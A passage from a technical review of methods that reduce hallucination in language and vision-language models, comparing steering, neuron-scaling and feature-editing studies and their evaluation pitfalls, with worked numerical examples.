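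| TriviaQA | Free text | 41.6 | 43.2 | 43.5 | 44.0 | 44.3 |
| TruthfulQA, combined | Free text | 66.5 | 60.0 | 69.7 | 76.6 | 70.8 |

The largest gain, 11.0 points on StoryCloze, has little to do with hallucination, because choosing a plausible ending to a story does not test factual knowledge. The gains on the factual tests were 2.7 points on TriviaQA, 2.1 on MC1 and 4.3 on the combined TruthfulQA score. On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers rose from 66.8% to 75.1%, but the share of informative answers fell from 99.5% to 94.2%, so evasive replies may account for much of the rise in truthfulness.

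Zhang and colleagues base their claim to outperform SADI on a comparison with its neuron variant alone. SADI on attention heads beats LLM-CAS on five of the seven tests in the table and doesn't require training an agent. Even CAA, which adds the same vector on every question, averages 73.4% on the first four tests, compared with 73.7% for LLM-CAS. The comparison figures match those of Wang and colleagues to the second decimal place, so Zhang and colleagues probably copied them instead of running SADI themselves.

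On another model, Mistral-7B, accuracy on StoryCloze rose from 21.5% to 34.4%, but random guessing between two endings would give 50%. Scores this far below chance suggest a problem with the prompt or with how the researchers read the model's choice. The intervention may have reduced that problem without improving the model's judgement.

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of LLM-CAS on the first four multiple-choice tests in the table. When they replaced the mask with random neurons, average accuracy fell from 73.7% to 68.8%, the same as with no intervention, so the choice of neurons clearly matters here. Accuracy fell to 65.7% when they replaced the trained agent with random actions, and to 63.4% with both replacements. The published paper says that removing both parts has a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects, but by its own figures the combined loss of 10.3 points is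 smaller than the sum of the separate losses of 4.8 and 8.0 points.

None of these tests shows that choosing a perturbation separately for each question helps. A better control would be to find the single best perturbation for each task and apply it to every question. During training, the agent's input includes a score for the unmodified answer, and on multiple-choice questions that score depends on the correct option. If the agent also received this score at test time, it could learn to leave correct answers unchanged, which would inflate the results. The main text of the paper doesn't explain how the researchers obtained these scores at test time.

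Zhang and colleagues report the resources needed to run the method only in a chart, with separate bars for the agent's decision, the mask and the language model. The agent requires scores for the unmodified answer, so for a free-text reply the model must write at least two answers, and the first must be scored. They ran the experiments on eight NVIDIA A100 processors. They promise code but do not link to any, and no one appears to have independently reproduced the results.

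### Choosing attention heads for each question

Liao and colleagues choose both the attention heads and the direction of the change for each question. Their method, QRAE, starts with several true and false answers to each training question. For every head, it measures how well the activations separate the two groups:

score = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (σ₊ + σ₋)

μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations on true and false answers, and σ₊ and σ₋ are the variances within each group. If the squared distance between the averages is 4 and both variances are 1, the score is 2. If both variances are 4 instead, the groups overlap more and the score is 0.5.

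A new question comes without a list of true and false answers, so Liao and colleagues train a network to predict each head's score from its activation. QRAE then edits the 48 heads with the highest predicted scores. A second network adjusts a general truthfulness direction for each question. They train it to make adjustments that favour true answers over false ones, and the best answer over other true ones.

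The table gives TruthfulQA results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with each part of the method tested separately.

| Version | MC1 (multiple choice) | Combined score (free text) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 39.1 | 62.0 |
| Heads chosen for each question | 46.3 | 74.2 |
| Direction adjusted for each question | 61.3 | 83.3 |
| Both | 63.3 | 85.1 |

These gains are much larger than SADI's on the same model. Most of the improvement comes from adjusting the direction, and choosing the heads for each question adds only about two points more. This is discouraging for methods that scale neurons, because scaling a neuron changes the output only along that neuron's fixed column. Scaling a different mix of neurons changes the overall direction, but allows much less freedom than using a network to compute a vector for each question.

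QRAE also depends heavily on its training data. Liao and colleagues trained it on half of TruthfulQA and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves, so the training and test questions had the same style. Training and testing on the same dataset raised MC1 by 24.2 points on TruthfulQA, 17.2 on Natural Questions and 14.5 on TriviaQA, compared with 3.7 to 8.8 points when the two datasets differed. The transfer tests used only multiple-choice scoring, so it is unclear how well the improvement in free text carries over to other questions. Liao and colleagues report a modest increase in running time, smaller than SADI's, and have published their code. No one else appears to have reproduced their results yet.

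### Acting only when a detector signals risk

A gate leaves the model unchanged unless a detector signals a problem, as in the method of Yocam and colleagues. In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) tested gates in more detail on Gemma-3-12B and MedGemma-1.5-4B. The models answered questions about patient records while the user insisted on a false claim, such as the wrong hospital department.

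One detector looks for false claims in the user's latest message and another looks for pressure to agree. Each outputs a number between 0 and 1. The method then shifts selected attention heads by

strength × detector output × decay × normal spread of the head × direction

The direction points from the average activation for answers that give in toward the average for answers that stick to the record. The decay makes the shift fade after the first few tokens. With a strength of 6 and a detector output of 0.78, the shift starts at about 4.7 times the head's normal spread. The head is unchanged if the detector output is 0.

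Tripathi and colleagues ran 600 conversations per model in which the user became increasingly insistent. Without steering, MedGemma gave in at some point in 570 of them. Steering made it hold out longer in 551 conversations and give in sooner in 12. For Gemma, the figures were 487 and 48. Another language model judged the answers, which were all free text. The correct fact was always in the record, so these tests are closer to the compliance tests for H-neurons than to tests of factual recall.

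The paper does not compare gated steering with leaving the same steering on all the time, so the benefit of the gate is unknown. The method increased running time by a factor of 1.85 for MedGemma and 1.03 for Gemma. The results date from August 2026, and no one outside the team seems to have reproduced them.

The gate for false claims opened about 4% of the time on ordinary questions, but it was far less selective when the user had a good reason to object. In 100 conversations, Tripathi and colleagues inserted a wrong answer and then had the user ask the model to check the record again. MedGemma's detector for false claims averaged 0.993 out of 1 on these justified requests. The model rejected information from the record in only two cases, but a detector that scores this high on any challenge does little to distinguish good objections from bad ones.

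False alarms matter most when a model is usually right. We again use the model with 800 correct and 200 wrong answers, and assume that the intervention repairs 10% of the wrong answers it acts on and spoils 5% of the right ones. We add a detector with an AUROC of 0.82 and assume that its scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers on which the gate opens.

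| False-alarm rate | Correct answers disturbed | Wrong answers caught | Repaired | Spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 32 | 65 | 6.5 | 1.6 | +4.9 |
| 10% | 80 | 101 | 10.1 | 4.0 | +6.1 |
| 20% | 160 | 135 | 13.5 | 8.0 | +5.5 |
| No gate | 800 | 200 | 20.0 | 40.0 | −20.0 |

At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the gate intervenes on 80 correct answers, and 44% of its interventions are unnecessary. It still turns a loss of 20 correct answers into a gain of about six. The gain is small because the gate also misses half of the wrong answers. With a model that gets 950 of the 1,000 questions right, the same detector would flag 95 correct answers and only about 25 wrong ones. The intervention would then repair 2.5 answers and spoil 4.8, a net loss of about two correct answers even with the gate.

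A repair rate of 10% may also be too optimistic. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), steering along probe directions corrected none of the hallucinated answers in any of seven models (117 million to 7 billion parameters), at any of six strengths. Gating an intervention that corrects nothing cannot improve accuracy. The steering changed only one layer and one token position, however, so other forms might do better.

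The model can also abstain when the detector signals risk. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a probe that checks every token for invented names, dates and citations while the model writes. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and it adds almost nothing to the running time. Abstaining doesn't require correcting the answer, but every false alarm withholds a correct answer. In the example with 800 correct answers and a false-alarm rate of 10%, abstaining would reduce the hallucination rate from 20% to 9.9% and accuracy from 80% to 72%.

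Long answers also give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a reply contains 30 names and dates, all correct, and the probe has a 4% chance of wrongly flagging each one. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.96³⁰, or about 71%. A system that abandoned the whole reply at the first alarm would therefore discard most such replies, even though they contained no errors.

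## Interventions against invented objects in image descriptions

All the experiments described so far used only text. A vision-language model describes an image or answers questions about it, so the evidence for what it writes is part of its input. Its typical error is object hallucination, which means naming something the image does not contain, such as a fork on a table that holds only food.

### From image to text

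In LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many of these studies use, an image encoder divides the picture into small patches and computes a vector for each. A small network, the projector, converts these vectors to the size the language model uses. The language model then processes them like the vectors of ordinary tokens and writes its reply. Other models tokenise the image by replacing each patch's vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, the codebook, so images and text consist of the same kind of token.

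An invented object can come from the image encoder or the language model. *NoLan* (2026) suggests the language model is the source, because when LLaVA-1.5 gave wrong answers about objects, its image encoder alone could usually tell whether the object was there. *FADE* (2026) measured how far each part of the language model pushed towards the correct answer. Feed-forward layers 16 to 22 scored +8.4 on average for 40 correct answers and −3.5 for 10 wrong ones, while attention scored slightly above zero for both. Ten wrong answers is a very small sample, and the result covers seven whole layers rather than particular neurons.

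### Measuring invented objects

POPE is a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?", half of them about absent objects. One version uses random absent objects, and another uses common ones. The hardest version, called adversarial, uses absent objects that often appear with those in the picture.

Higher accuracy on POPE does not always mean fewer invented objects. In *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), one steering method raised accuracy on random objects from 83.3% to 90.0%. The model recognised 90% of the objects that were present, up from 73%, but the published figures imply that it also wrongly confirmed about 9% of the absent ones, up from 6%.

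CHAIR scores captions that the model writes freely, by comparing the objects they mention with a list of those in the image:

CHAIR_i = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = captions with an invented object / all captions

Suppose one caption mentions four real objects and another mentions six objects, two of them invented. CHAIR_i is 2/10, or 20%, and CHAIR_s is 1/2, or 50%. Recall is the share of the real objects that the captions mention.

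Shorter captions score better on CHAIR because they offer fewer chances for error. *ONLY* (2025) reports a CHAIR_s of 26.2% for LLaVA-1.5 when captions are limited to 64 tokens and 55.0% when the limit is 128. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, therefore recommends reporting caption length and correct content alongside the score, and testing each method on both POPE and CHAIR.

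### Contrastive Neuron Steering

Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*, intervene in the image encoder before the language model writes anything. Their "neurons" are sparse-autoencoder features rather than single units of the encoder. The autoencoder converts a vector v from the encoder into activations for about 65,000 features:

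z(v) = TopK(ReLU(W_enc v − b))

W_enc and b are learned, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the 20 largest activations. A second matrix turns z back into an approximation of v.

Ten features, which Lyu and colleagues call "always-on", ranked among the 20 most active for every image. They respond to general textures and colours. The others are specific to the image and respond to things such as cats or grass.

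To decide which features to change, the method adds random noise to a copy of the image and compares the activations for the clean image, z(v), with those for the noisy one, z(v′):

Δz = z(v) − z(v′)

z̃ = z(v) + λ Δz

The method sets Δz to zero for the ten always-on features, and λ controls the strength of the intervention. The best setting was λ = 1. With λ = 1, a feature that falls from 3 to 1 under noise is raised to 5, and a feature that appears only in the noisy copy, with an activation of 1.5, is set to −1.5. The autoencoder converts z̃ back into vectors for the language model.

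The contrast finds features that depend on the image, but some of these may be wrong. In one example, a fork feature was active for a dining table without a fork. If noise weakened that feature, the method would amplify it. Lyu and colleagues corrected this by suppressing the feature by hand, after they knew the answer. In another example, they set a dog feature to −10 to stop the model from reporting a dog, which would probably also stop it from reporting a real one.

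Lyu and colleagues' main causal test has a similar weakness. Zeroing the image-specific features lowered accuracy on POPE from 84.6% to 63.1%, whereas zeroing random features hardly changed it. But the random features came from outside the 20 most active, so most of them were probably close to zero already. Lyu and colleagues conclude that disrupting image-specific features causes hallucination, but the published scores imply that the model mainly got worse at detecting objects that were present. It missed about 50% of them instead of 13%, while the share of absent objects it falsely confirmed rose only from about 18% to 24%.

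The full method improved the results of all five tested models, which date from 2023 and early 2024. The table shows percentages before and after the intervention.

| Model | POPE accuracy, adversarial | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 75.9 → 79.2 | 55.1 → 51.2 | 16.4 → 14.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 75.1 → 78.3 | 50.4 → 47.6 | 14.7 → 13.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 74.2 → 77.6 | 57.4 → 52.2 | 17.6 → 15.2 |
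| Qwen-VL | 82.5 → 85.9 | 52.1 → 48.7 | 16.7 → 14.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 79.4 → 82.6 | 30.2 → 29.2 | 10.9 → 9.6 |

For LLaVA-1.5 7B, most of the gain on adversarial questions came from recognising more real objects (about 92%, up from 87%). False confirmations fell only from about 35% to 34% on these questions, but from about 18% to 13% on questions about random objects.

The caption results are better evidence that the model invents fewer objects. On AMBER, another captioning test, the share of captions with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 34.7%, and coverage of real objects rose from 51.0% to 52.4%, so the model was not simply mentioning fewer objects. Gains on HallusionBench, which tests reasoning about images, were under one point. Lyu and colleagues found no loss on four general tests of image understanding. Accuracy on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their photographs,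 rose from 50.0% to 50.9%, and the score on MM-Vet rose from 31.1 to 32.4. The paper reports no confidence intervals, so the smaller gains may be noise.

On LLaVA-1.5, six other methods in Lyu and colleagues' table have either a lower CHAIR_i than theirs or the same CHAIR_i and a lower CHAIR_s, although they say that their method consistently outperforms earlier ones. Its advantages are that it combines well with other methods and adds little computation. It needs one extra pass through the image encoder and increased running time by 14%, while a method that compares predictions for clean and noisy images doubled the running time.

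### Amplifying neurons that signal absence

In *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) scaled individual feed-forward neurons in the language part of LLaVA-1.5. They built 600 pairs of images that differ in one element, such as a dog lying on a meadow and a dog lying on a bed. Each image comes with a question that fits it and one that fits the other image. They looked for neurons whose activation at the word that differs between the two questions depends on whether the image supports that word.

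For each neuron, they sorted the activations into bins and computed

score = 1 − Σ_k √(p_k q_k)

where p_k and q_k are the shares of activations in bin k for present and absent things. Identical distributions score 0 and distributions with no overlap score 1. With two bins, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 for present things and 0.1 and 0.9 for absent ones give 1 − (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.4.

Kim and colleagues took the 100 highest-scoring neurons in each layer from 8 to 16 and changed their activations at the meaningful words of the question. These 900 neurons are about 0.26% of the total. The table breaks down accuracy by the correct answer.

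| Intervention | Correct answer "yes" | Correct answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 48.0% |
| Selected neurons zeroed | 96.0% | 41.5% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 95.2% | 50.5% |
| Random neurons zeroed | 95.2% | 48.5% |
| Random neurons doubled | 95.2% | 47.7% |

Because these neurons signal that something is missing, amplifying them reduces errors, whereas suppressing H-neurons is supposed to do so. Zeroing the neurons had a fairly clear effect, adding 39 errors in 600 questions. Doubling them corrected only 15 on balance, but it did not make the model deny things that were present. Kim and colleagues selected and tested the neurons on the same dataset, so the effects could be smaller on new questions.

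Using the neurons as a detector produced larger improvements. On yes-or-no questions, a classifier trained on the activations replaces the model's answer with "no" if it flags a word in the question and "yes" otherwise. In captions, the classifier checks each word after the model writes it. If it flags the word, the software goes back one step and forces the model to choose another.

### Zeroing early attention in models with tokenised images

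In *Where Hallucinations Live*, Hegde, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied VILA-U, a model that tokenises images and answers "yes" to 81% of POPE questions. They corrupted images, tracked how the disturbance spread through 25 models, and traced this kind of bias to attention in the first layer, which carries information from the image tokens to the end of the prompt. Their intervention sets that layer's entire attention output to zero, which is much coarser than changing a neuron. They found no small group of heads to target instead, because half of the attention to the image was spread across 13 of the 32 heads.

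The researchers trained two new projectors for LLaVA-1.6, one with a codebook and one without, to test whether tokenising causes the bias towards answering "yes". The model with a codebook answered "yes" to 85.5% of POPE questions, and zeroing the first layer's attention cut this to 14.1%. In the model without a codebook, the share fell only from 13.7% to 8.7%. But both models got only about half of the answers right, so the comparison only shows a codebook's effect on a barely functioning model. The intervention also works only on certain models, and it lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL, which does not use a codebook, by 34.3 points.

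Hegde and colleagues then had VILA-U describe 500 images. Zeroing the attention reduced mentions of invented objects from 310 to 192, while mentions of real ones fell from about 2,700 to 2,500. CHAIR_i fell from 10.3% to 7.1%, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction was 0.8 to 5.4 points. Recall of real objects fell from 58.5% to 51.6%.

The captions were also half as long, averaging 78 words instead of 158. When the researchers cut each original caption to the length of its counterpart, CHAIR_i for the originals fell to 9.5%, leaving a difference of 2.4 points that length does not explain. They give no confidence interval for this smaller difference, but one about as wide as the first would come close to zero.

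Nearly all of the reduction came from the 76 images whose original captions had two or more invented objects. These captions lost 1.59 invented objects on average, while the other 424 hardly changed (+0.01). Hegde and colleagues infer that the intervention acts where hallucination occurs and leaves accurate captions alone. Part of this pattern would be expected after any change, because a caption with no invented objects cannot lose any, and captions with unusually many errors tend to have fewer the second time. But chance alone would also have added errors to the other captions and kept the total about the same, so it does not explain the overall reduction.

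The average for the 424 images can also hide errors that appear and disappear in equal numbers. Across all 500 captions, invented chairs fell from 34 to 8 and oranges from 41 to 11, but invented dining tables rose from 20 to 43 and sports balls from 8 to 25.

### Why success on yes-or-no questions need not carry over to captions

Using VILA-U, Hegde and colleagues compared their intervention with two methods that adjust next-token probabilities. VCD (visual contrastive decoding) compares the model's predictions for the clean image with those for a noisy one, and DoLA compares predictions from the last layer with those from an earlier layer.

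| Method | POPE accuracy | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | Recall | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 35.8% | 10.3% | 58.5% | 158 |
| First-layer attention zeroed | 66.1% | 17.6% | 7.1% | 51.6% | 78 |
| VCD | 72.9% | 20.6% | 10.7% | 43.9% | 84 |
| DoLA | 79.4% | 31.8% | 9.9% | 55.4% | 156 |

DoLA is by far the best method on POPE but hardly changes the captions. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions, so each answer depends on two tokens, and VILA-U strongly favours "yes". Anything that makes "yes" less likely will correct many false answers, even if the model's reading of the image is no more accurate. Captions can't be corrected this way because the objects to mention aren't given in advance, each name is one of many possible words, and an early mistake can lead to others.

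CHAIR_s can be misleading. With VCD, it fell by 15 points because the captions were shorter and mentioned fewer objects, even though the share of mentioned objects that were invented rose slightly.

The comparison is not entirely fair to VCD and DoLA. Hegde and colleagues tried 36 settings for the two methods on yes-or-no questions and used the best-performing ones to generate captions. Other settings might have produced better captions.

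The results of Kim and colleagues also show that a method can improve one measure with little improvement in the other. Their detector raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on adversarial POPE questions from 79.8% to 84.8% but lowered its CHAIR_s only from 60.0% to 58.6%. In InstructBLIP, both improved substantially, with accuracy rising from 74.9% to 82.4% and CHAIR_s falling from 65.2% to 49.4%.

### Is the target easier to isolate than in recall of facts?

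Huang points out that researchers can change an image while keeping the question the same. Any neuron or feature whose activation then changes must be responding to the image rather than the wording. Factual recall has no equally simple comparison, because the fact is stored in the model's weights and researchers cannot remove it from the input. This makes it harder to rule out neurons that only respond to obscure subjects.

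A model is more likely to have the correct answer available when describing an image than when recalling a fact, which it may never have learned. If the image encoder has detected that there is no fork in the image, an intervention only has to make the language model use that information.

A useful target may therefore be easier to isolate for invented objects than for false facts, but none of these studies tested this, and some of their results count against it. Kim and colleagues needed 900 neurons to gain 2.5 points, and the attention that Hegde and colleagues removed was spread across many heads. A direct test would select neurons in the same vision-language model twice, once using questions about images and once using general-knowledge questions. It would then compare how stable each set is when the selection is repeated and how many errors are corrected by scaling its neurons.

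## How errors shift and what other abilities change

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions twice, first unmodified and then with some neurons suppressed. Each row of this invented example shows how one kind of reply changed.

| Before | Correct after | Wrong after | Abstained after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 530 | 10 | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong | 25 | 200 | 75 | 300 |
| Abstained | 5 | 10 | 85 | 100 |
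| Total after | 560 | 220 | 220 | 1,000 |

The hallucination rate falls from 30% to 22%, and accuracy falls from 60% to 56%. The error rate among attempted answers falls from 33.3% (300/900) to 28.2% (220/780).

The hallucination rate alone overstates the improvement, because only 25 of the 300 wrong answers became correct. Another 75 became abstentions, as did 60 correct answers, so 44% of the 135 new abstentions replaced a correct answer. The intervention also produced 20 new wrong answers, half of them on questions where the model had previously abstained.

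Whether the intervention helps overall depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a correct answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k, the intervention changes the total from 600 − 300k to 560 − 220k, so it helps only if k is greater than 0.5. It lowers the total in a quiz with no penalty for guessing (k = 0) and raises it by 40 points when k = 1.

A useful baseline is to withhold answers at random. Withholding 120 of the original 900 answers would remove about 80 correct and 40 wrong ones, leaving 520 correct and 260 wrong, so the error rate among attempts would stay at 33.3%. The intervention in the example does better than this, so it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

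Even all three rates together can hide a lot. A different intervention could produce exactly the same totals:

| Before | Correct after | Wrong after | Abstained after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 440 | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong | 100 | 120 | 80 |
| Abstained | 20 | 20 | 60 |

This intervention corrects four times as many wrong answers, but it also introduces 100 new errors instead of 20. Anyone who had checked the original model on the questions they cared about would have to repeat those checks on the modified model.

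The accuracy tests of H-neurons do not include such a table, and on FaithEval Nguyen counted only the individual responses that switched between following a false passage and resisting it. The best evidence about responses that change to or from abstention comes from experiments on learned features rather than single neurons.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that a model recognises a name. They took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters for facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

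They then used sparse autoencoders to break down the residual stream at the last token of each name. Each feature got a score:

separation = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active

A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones scores 0.85, the difference between the two rates. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for known names. The feature selected for each direction was the one whose lowest score across the four types of name was the highest, which favours features that work for every type. Features active on more than 2% of random tokens were excluded. The best features are in the middle layers, from about layer 9 in the smaller model.

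The resulting pair of features reacts to small changes in a name. The known-name feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", while the unknown-name feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". On the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name feature was active more often and the known-name feature less often, as expected if the features track familiarity.

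Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features affect behaviour by adding one feature's direction to the residual stream at the end of the name and at the tokens that follow the question. They used 100 questions about unknown names and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse almost every time for all four types of name. Strengthening the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals. When they edited the weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply. They compared these results with those from ten random features at the same strength. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

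The experiment measured how often replies about unknown names move between "wrong" and "abstained" in the table of moves. It provides much less evidence about how many correct answers are lost. A model that refused every question would score perfectly on the main test. One refusal to answer a question about a famous basketball player shows that steering can also suppress a correct answer, but a single reply doesn't give a rate.

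The intervention is also very strong. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the residual stream. If the two are perpendicular, their sum is √5, or about 2.2, times as long as the original stream. Each layer rescales its input to a standard size, so the original content has only about 45% of its usual strength.

A series of replies about the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player unknown to the model, shows how irregular the effect can be.

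| Strength | Reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | Invents a birthplace: Berlin |
| 100 | Says only that he was born in Germany |
| 200 to 400 | Says it lacks the information |
| 500 | Describes him as a professional soccer player |
| 600 | Says it cannot give his birthplace |
| 700 | Opens with a stray question mark and asks for the correct spelling |
| 800 to 1,000 | Opens with a stray letter, misspells his name and calls him a soccer player |
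| 1,100 | Connects him with baseball |
| 1,200 | Opens with a fragment of a word, then refuses |

In one example, a wrong answer becomes an abstention, then a different wrong answer, then an abstention again as the intervention strength changes. The second wrong answer occurs within the range of strengths used in the main experiment, 400 to 550. Counting stock refusal phrases may therefore miss some refusals that are worded differently, and it cannot show how many of the remaining replies contain new fabrications.

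Steering towards "unknown" also interferes with recall, in addition to changing how often the model answers. In Gemma 2 2B, certain attention heads in later layers copy facts about a name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the known-name feature increased this attention, while adding the unknown-name feature reduced it, even for known names. Steering towards "unknown" therefore makes less of the stored information available for the answer.

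### A default pathway to "can't answer"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers with 30 million learned features, traced which features influenced one another on a given prompt, and checked the result by changing those features in the original model.

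When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him. Researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active whenever a user addresses the assistant switch this group on, so the model declines questions by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the group's activity further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the group, and the model answers "Basketball".

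Changing the features could make the model guess or keep it from giving a correct answer. When the model was asked about Batkin, strengthening the known-answer features made it name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them when it was asked about Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of the correct answer. However, strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan.

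The pathway can also explain an ordinary hallucination. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several known-answer features were weakly active, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the known-answer features strongly enough, the model refused instead. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of Lindsey's co-authors, the model responded without any intervention that it could not confidently name a paper.

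The Karpathy example shows why it is hard to remove false answers without losing correct ones. A familiar name indicates that the model has some information about a person, but not whether it has the particular fact requested. Weakening the familiarity signal turns the false answer about Karpathy into an abstention, but it can also remove the correct answer about Jordan. To remove only false answers, an intervention would need a signal that the requested fact is missing, rather than one that depends on the name.

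Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that comes closer to this. In an older Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, they excluded all refusals and compared the remaining correct and wrong answers. One feature, active just before the model starts to answer, distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.73, which is better than chance but not good enough to avoid many false alarms. In ordinary text, the feature responds to undisclosed or uncertain information, such as the cause of a fire that is still under investigation.

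The evidence from Claude comes from selected cases, so it doesn't show how often the effects occur. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also had to make changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity, which they take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism.

Neither experiment shows that scaling a few neurons would have the same effect, because the neurons' scaled columns would have to add up to the unknown-name direction.

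The results suggest one way suppressing H-neurons could backfire. If some H-neurons merely signal an unfamiliar name and help trigger abstentions, suppressing them would produce more invented answers, much as happened with images when Kim and colleagues zeroed absence neurons. Counting abstentions separately would reveal this effect.

### Knowledge, reasoning, fluency and calibration

Suppressing neurons can also affect replies unrelated to hallucination, but the main experiments barely cover this. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Cavus and colleagues report tests of general ability beyond short factual questions.

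In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, suppressing neurons selected for one task had almost no average effect on the other five. These tasks include school science and legal questions, so broad damage to knowledge seems unlikely in the three models tested. But the tasks involve choosing an option, which does not test whether a model can carry out a long chain of reasoning.

Long chains of reasoning are more vulnerable to small disturbances. Suppose that suppressing neurons spoils an extra 1% of reasoning steps and that a single bad step ruins the solution. Models would lose about 1% of their correct answers on one-step questions, but 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, on 20-step problems. The loss could be smaller in practice because models sometimes correct their mistakes. Whatever its size, it probably wouldn't show up on a short-answer test.

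Fluency is easier to measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts ordinary text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each actual token)

If a model gives each token a probability of 1/10 on average (the geometric mean), its perplexity is 10. If an intervention lowers that probability to 1/11, the perplexity rises to 11, even if the text still reads well. Visible damage, such as the stray fragments in the replies about Leo Barnhorst, appears only when the intervention disturbs the model much more.

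The amount of steering a model can take before its output degrades may also vary by language. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* extends to Arabic the work of Ferrando and colleagues, who tested only English. Amplifying Arabic features to three times their normal activity or more made German, Spanish, Polish and Dutch words appear in the output, an effect that an English test would not have detected.

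Text can also stay well formed after its content has badly degraded, as happened with the references that Chen and colleagues obtained by amplifying the title neurons. A fluency score therefore cannot replace a test of knowledge. A single test of knowledge is not enough either, because suppressing the citation neurons improved results for some fields and worsened them for others.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70%. A common measure groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps:

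calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 80% confidence, of which 75% are right, and 400 with 50% confidence, of which 45% are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05. If an intervention raises every confidence by 10 points without changing any answer, the calibration error triples to 0.15. Accuracy and the hallucination rate stay the same, but a user who relies on the model's confidence is worse off.

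Ferrando and colleagues show that steering can shift expressed confidence in this way. They asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a name, and compared the scores for "Yes" and "No". The model already scored "Yes" higher for unknown names, and strengthening the known-name feature slightly widened the gap. Strengthening the unknown-name feature shifted the scores towards "No" for known names. Both changes made the model's statements about its own knowledge less accurate. A full measurement of calibration would need confidence values for many answers.

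Over-refusal occurs when a model declines questions it could have answered correctly, which moves those answers from "correct" to "abstained". In the first invented example, it affects 60 of 600 answers, or 10%. Testing for it requires questions that the unmodified model answers correctly, but the main test by Ferrando and colleagues used unknown names. A related drawback is that suppressing H-neurons made Gemma 3 4B slightly less likely to follow the text of a document it was given.

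Detecting small side effects requires a large test. When researchers compare the same questions before and after an intervention, the standard error of the net change in accuracy is at most √(c/n), where c is the share of questions whose result changes and n is the number of questions. If 5% of the results change, the 95% margin of error is about 2 points with 500 questions and about 0.6 points with 5,000. A 500-question test could easily miss a one-point loss of general knowledge, which may be as large as the intervention's intended benefit.

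### Why one neuron can serve several functions

Some side effects are likely if neurons take part in more than one kind of computation. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Suppressing this neuron because it responds to citations would also remove its contribution to the model's handling of Korean.

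The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, an observation about what activates a neuron, from superposition, which is one possible reason for it.

A layer with two neurons shows how superposition works. It can represent three concepts by giving each a direction in the plane, spaced 120 degrees apart:

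A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

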